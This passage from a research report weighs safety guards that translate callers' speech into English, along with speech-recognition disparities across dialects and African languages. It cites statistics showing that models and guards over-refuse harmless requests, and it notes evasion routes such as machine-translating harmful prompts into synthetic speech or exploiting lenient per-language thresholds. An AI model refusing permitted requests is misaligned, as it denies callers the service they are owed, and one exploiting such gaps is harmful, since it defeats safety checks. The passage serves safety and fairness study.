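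Holding back the answer is harder when a voice model replies while the user is still talking. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes two models, released in July 2026, that listen and respond continuously instead of waiting for the user's turn to end. A gate for such a model would have to judge unfinished sentences, delay the conversation, or interrupt an answer that has already begun. The first option is especially risky when the harmful word comes at the end of the sentence.

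### What OpenAI says about moderating voice sessions

OpenAI uses more than one layer of protection. According to its system card, it trained the GPT-Live models themselves to respond safely. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that, for developers who build on its voice models, OpenAI also runs classifiers on live sessions and can halt some conversations that break its rules on harmful content. Developers can add their own safeguards. A classifier applied to an English translation of the session would be the gate described here, while one applied to the audio would not depend on translation. Unlike blocking a request, halting a conversation may happen after the user has heard part of the answer.

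Developers who add their own transcript check need to know where the transcript comes from. One developer's *Bug Report* on OpenAI's forum describes using gpt-realtime-2 to answer the user and a separate model, gpt-realtime-whisper, to transcribe the user's speech. The transcript therefore showed how the second model interpreted the audio, which may differ from what the answering model understood. The developer also reports that the answering model spoke nonsense two or three times that did not appear in the log of its replies. This account is unconfirmed and covers about two weeks of testing in English, but a check of the log alone would miss such replies.

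OpenAI also sells the parts for a translating gate. Its *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) announces a live translation model that accepts speech in more than 70 languages, a small fraction of the 1,600 that Omnilingual can transcribe. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces Realtime Voice AI for Translation, Transcription, and Task Handling*, translation costs $0.034 a minute and live transcription $0.017. Running both on a three-minute call would cost about 15 cents, on top of the price of the model that answers. That cost could determine whether the developer of a free advice line with many callers checks every call or only some.

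## What the errors cost the speakers

Almost everyone who calls a voice service has a harmless request, so most of a front end's mistakes affect these callers, and they affect some groups far more than others. The best evidence comes from tests of speech recognition, surveys of English speakers who use it, and typed prompts in African languages.

### Burdens on a harmless caller

Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of more than 400 studies, use the term *service disparity* for a system that works much less well for some groups than for others. They describe the result as a "functional tax" or, at worst, a denial of service. A front end can add to that tax in five ways, depending on its placement:

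| Burden | Gate placement | Replacement placement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | None added, because the model hears the original speech | Whenever the English loses or changes the meaning |
| False refusal | When the guard flags the English | When the guard flags the English or the model refuses it |
| Delay | Small if the check runs while the model prepares its answer | Every step adds to the wait |
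| Lost tone or local meaning | Affects only the check | Affects the answer too |
| Having to repeat or switch to English | When the check needs a clearer request | When the check or the model needs one |

A very small transcription error can produce a wrong answer. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a paper on a phone assistant for patients, describes a common failure in which a speech recogniser transcribes the Spanish "sí" (yes) as the letter "C" or the English word "see". If a patient said "sí" when asked whether she took her tablets, this error would lose her whole answer.

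Even an acceptable translation can easily lose the speaker's tone. A young Swahili speaker might greet an assistant with "shikamoo", a respectful greeting that calls for the reply "marahaba". A front end would probably translate it as "hello". If that translation replaces the audio, the model has no sign that the caller expects "marahaba", whereas a front end used only as a gate lets the model receive the original greeting.

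### Gaps between groups of speakers

Speech recognisers serve some groups much worse than others even in English, the language with the most data. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, ran interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They matched 2,141 clips from each group by speaker age, speaker gender and clip length. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Every system made more errors on Black speakers, with rates ranging from 27% for Black and 15% for white speakers on Microsoft's system to 45% and 23% on Apple's.

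The averages understate how much worse the service was for the Black speakers. If we count transcripts with a word error rate above 50% as useless, then 23% of the Black speakers' clips had useless transcripts, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers' clips.

The cause seems to be pronunciation rather than wording. The gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, and three public language models could predict the Black speakers' sentences slightly better. A developer who tested a guard only on correct written text would miss this disparity. The systems are old and have probably improved since, but the same method would suit testing a front end today.

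Invented text is rarer, but it can add violence to a harmless request. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 clips of English speech through Whisper in spring 2023. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Whisper invented phrases or sentences in 1.7% of their clips and 1.2% of the other speakers' clips. In one case, a speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper added text in which someone "killed a number of people".

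Of the transcripts with invented text, 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes. That is about 27 in every 10,000 clips, and a guard might block some of those speakers for words they never said. Pauses seem to contribute to the invented text. On average, 41% of a clip from a speaker with aphasia contained no speech, compared with 15% for other speakers. The team suggests that non-native speakers and others who hesitate often could have the same problem, but did not test this.

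OpenAI seems to have fixed much of it. When the team retested the 187 affected clips in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. But *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. Much of that text was filler, such as acknowledgements and subtitle phrases, which a guard would probably let through.

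In code-switched speech, the gap can appear within a single sentence. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Okocha and Grant, 2026) tested eleven systems on 2,000 recordings of English mixed with Yorùbá. The eight that produced reasonably faithful transcripts got 33% to 46% of the English words wrong, and at least 96.6% of the Yorùbá words. Speakers who relied more on Yorùbá got worse transcripts, with an error rate of about 83% in sentences that were mostly Yorùbá and about 42% in sentences that were mostly English.

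A well-chosen front end should do better than this, because several of these systems, including Parakeet, were built for English. The best recogniser in *AfriSwitch* had an overall word error rate of 45.5% on mixed Yorùbá, compared with 66.1% for the best one here, though on different recordings.

### What speakers do after an error

*Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a review of earlier research, reports that people can experience misrecognition as a small racial slight. Error rates don't measure such responses, and the review notes that most studies of users' experiences don't measure disparities between groups.

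Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed 215 people in Atlanta, the Gulf Coast, Miami Beach and Tucson, all speakers of underrepresented English dialects. These were some of the things they did when a system failed to understand them:

| Response | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Repeat themselves | 82.8% |
| Speak louder | 72.9% |
| Slow down | 71.3% |
| Change their words | 59.7% |
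| Stop using the technology | 49.8% |
| Ask another person to do it | 21.9% |

(The figures for speaking louder, slowing down and changing words leave out Atlanta, where the survey offered different options.)

Some participants blamed themselves, even when they knew the technology was at fault. One in Atlanta said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." A participant on the Gulf Coast described putting on a "white voice" to get a quick response from Siri.

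The survey had no comparison group, and people with bad experiences may have been more likely to take part. All the participants said they used voice technology regularly, so "stop using" may often have meant giving it up for one task or on one device. Even so, a front end that asks callers to confirm or repeat their requests would add to work that many of them already do.

Switching to English may not help much either. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) describes a voice assistant, available in English and four Indian languages, that helps people understand computer code. Of the students surveyed for it, 41.5% did not consider themselves proficient in English. *Voice-Based Chatbots for English Speaking Practice in Multilingual Low-Resource Indian Schools* (2026) reports that nearly all the pupils who practised English with a chatbot ran into recognition errors, most often with names and Hindi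 loanwords. A caller would need such words to ask about a local place or product.

### Two measures of fairness

A developer can use two measures to compare how a service treats speakers of different languages. Let *R*<sub>L</sub> be the benign refusal rate in language *L*, and *C*<sub>L</sub> the share of harmless requests in that language that get a correct answer. With *E* for English, the measures are:

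$$\text{refusal gap} = R_L - R_E \qquad \text{answer gap} = C_E - C_L$$

A positive gap means that speakers of *L* get worse service than English speakers.

Results on typed prompts show why a developer needs both. *TukaBench* gave 100 harmless prompts in each language to eight models. Averaging over the models gives:

| Language | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Refusal gap (points) | Answer gap (points) |
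|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.6% | 47.8% | 12.6% | – | – |
| Swahili | 37.6% | 44.6% | 17.8% | −3.1 | 2.0 |
| Igbo | 34.4% | 41.3% | 24.4% | −6.5 | 5.3 |
| Amharic | 31.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% | −10.3 | 8.1 |
| Yorùbá | 28.8% | 33.0% | 38.3% | −14.8 | 10.9 |

The models answered fewer prompts in Yorùbá than in any other language because they so often replied off-target, even though the refusal gap alone makes them seem to favour Yorùbá speakers.

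Refusal rates are high in every language because the prompts come from JailbreakBench's difficult harmless set. The automatic judge checked only whether a model answered, not whether the answer was correct. If wrong answers are more common in Yorùbá than in English, the gap in correct answers is wider than 10.9 points.

### Equal filters and unequal service

A guard can be equally accurate on everyone's clean English and still contribute to unequal service. Suppose a service uses replacement placement with one guard for all languages. The guard wrongly flags 5% of harmless requests when the English is intact and 15% when it is garbled. The model correctly answers 90% of the intact requests that pass, but none of the garbled ones. If *s* is the meaning survival rate, then:

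$$R = 0.05\,s + 0.15\,(1-s) \qquad C = s \times 0.95 \times 0.90$$

The earlier rule of thumb, in which intent depends on three words, gives values of *s* for typical English tests and for the best recognisers on spontaneous Swahili and Yorùbá:

| Language | *s* | Wrongly refused | Correctly answered | Refusal gap (points) | Answer gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.86 | 6.4% | 73.5% | – | – |
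| Swahili | 0.80 | 7.0% | 68.4% | 0.6 | 5.1 |
| Yorùbá | 0.39 | 11.1% | 33.3% | 4.7 | 40.2 |

More than half of the Yorùbá callers get a reply to something they didn't ask, rather than a refusal or a correct answer. The rule of thumb probably gives too pessimistic a value for *s*, but the example leaves out translation errors, which English speakers never face.

In gate placement, *s* affects only refusals. Yorùbá speakers would still have a refusal gap of 4.7 points, but those who were not refused would get an answer based on their own speech. Its quality would depend on how well the model understands spoken Yorùbá.

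### The argument over who pays

One objection to the front end is that it burdens a whole language community to stop a few attackers. Suppose 10 of a service's 10,000 daily requests are harmful. At the rates above, the guard would wrongly refuse about 1,109 harmless requests a day if the callers spoke Yorùbá, compared with 639 if they spoke English, and it could stop at most ten harmful ones. The attackers needn't belong to the community, because they could machine-translate a prompt and have a synthetic voice read it aloud.

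The defence may also help less in languages with less data, as *Translate, then Detect* warned for text. Speakers of the languages with the least data would then get the least protection and the most errors.

The objection is strongest when the model is already fairly safe. GPT-5.2 rarely complied with the directly translated harmful prompts in *TukaBench*. It answered 32% of the harmless prompts in Chichewa but only 16% in English, where it refused more, so even a perfect translation into English would halve the share of harmless Chichewa prompts it answered. Other defences can be just as bad for harmless users, as the silent-translation prompt was in *SpeechJBB*.

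The same communities also suffer when safety is weak in their language. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that several families of open models refused an average of 87.9% of harmful typed requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones, where the models often still answered harmless requests. A scam written in Hausa mostly hurts people who read Hausa, and someone in a crisis might get dangerous advice in their own language that an English speaker would not get.

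That study also offers some support for a different solution. The models' internal representations still distinguished harmful from harmless requests in low-resource languages, with an AUC above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages tested. Developers who can retrain or adjust a model might therefore be able to strengthen its refusals directly, without a translation step that introduces errors into harmless callers' requests.

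A front end should also be compared with the system that callers would otherwise get, not with a perfect one. That system may be a speech-native model that understands them no better. When Okocha and Grant tested one such model, Kimi-Audio, it got 97.5% of the Yorùbá words wrong. That result is a reason to doubt that it would understand requests in Yorùbá, although a model can sometimes understand a request that it can't transcribe.

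On average in *TukaBench*, the models answered 28.8% of the harmless prompts in Yorùbá and 39.6% in English. If garbled requests never get an answer, translating Yorùbá requests into English gets more of them answered only when *s*, the share that come through intact, is above roughly 0.73 (28.8 / 39.6). For Swahili, *s* has to be above about 0.95, because the models already answer almost as many prompts in Swahili as in English.

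The rule of thumb gives an *s* of 0.39 for Yorùbá and 0.80 for Swahili, so replacement would give both groups fewer answers. This comparison is somewhat biased against the front end, because the original-language figures come from typed prompts. A model given spoken Yorùbá would probably answer fewer than 28.8%.

For callers with harmless requests, replacing speech with an English translation makes the most sense in languages that the speech recogniser handles well but the answering model handles badly. Such languages may exist, but a shortage of data tends to weaken both systems.

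### Remedies and whom they help

Recording more local speech deals with the cause of many errors, but it helps some languages much more than others. After Olufemi and colleagues fine-tuned Omnilingual, its word error rate in Luganda was 11.2%, compared with 31.9% for the larger standard model. In Ikposo, a language of Togo and Ghana, the rate was still 69.2%, down from 84.3%. By the three-word rule, *s* would rise from 0.32 to 0.70 in Luganda but only from 0.004 to 0.03 in Ikposo, so the gap between the two languages would more than double.

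A small language doesn't necessarily need its own recogniser. One model trained on all 19 languages had an average error rate only 1.0 point higher than that of separate models. But training the shared model for longer made it better at some languages and worse at others, which a developer who looked only at the average would miss. The error rate fell from 40.5% to 36.7% in Tigrinya, which had more data, and rose from 33.1% to 35.0% in Acholi, which had less.

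In Liang and Wassink's survey, 75.5% of participants said they would provide voice samples. Providing them would be extra work for the people whom the technology serves worst, which is a good reason to pay them.

Setting the guard's threshold separately for each language could close the refusal gap, but it would help only callers whose requests the guard wrongly flags, not those whose requests lose their meaning. In the worked example, removing the guard entirely for Yorùbá would raise the share of correct answers only from 33.3% to 35.1%, while keeping the guard and raising *s* from 0.39 to 0.60 would raise the share to 51.3%. A more lenient threshold would also let through more harmful requests in Yorùbá, and attackers could switch to whichever language had the most lenient threshold.

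Human review can correct some false refusals if the reviewers speak the caller's language. *TukaBench* paid native speakers $0.20 for each answer they labelled. At that price, reviewing the 1,109 wrongly refused requests in the earlier example would cost about $222 a day. But a caller can't wait long for a decision, and a stranger would have to read or hear the request. Reviewers also won't see requests that the front end garbled into harmless sentences, unless the system forwards those with low recogniser confidence. Qualified reviewers would be hardest to find for the languages with the fewest speakers.

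Letting callers bypass translation would help those the answering model understands well. Some Swahili speakers might get better answers, and bilingual callers could choose to speak English. But if the bypass also skipped the safety check, attackers would use it too. The developer could instead move these callers from replacement to gate placement, where the model answers their original speech and the guard still checks the English translation. Bypassing translation would not help callers whose language neither the recogniser nor the answering model handles well.
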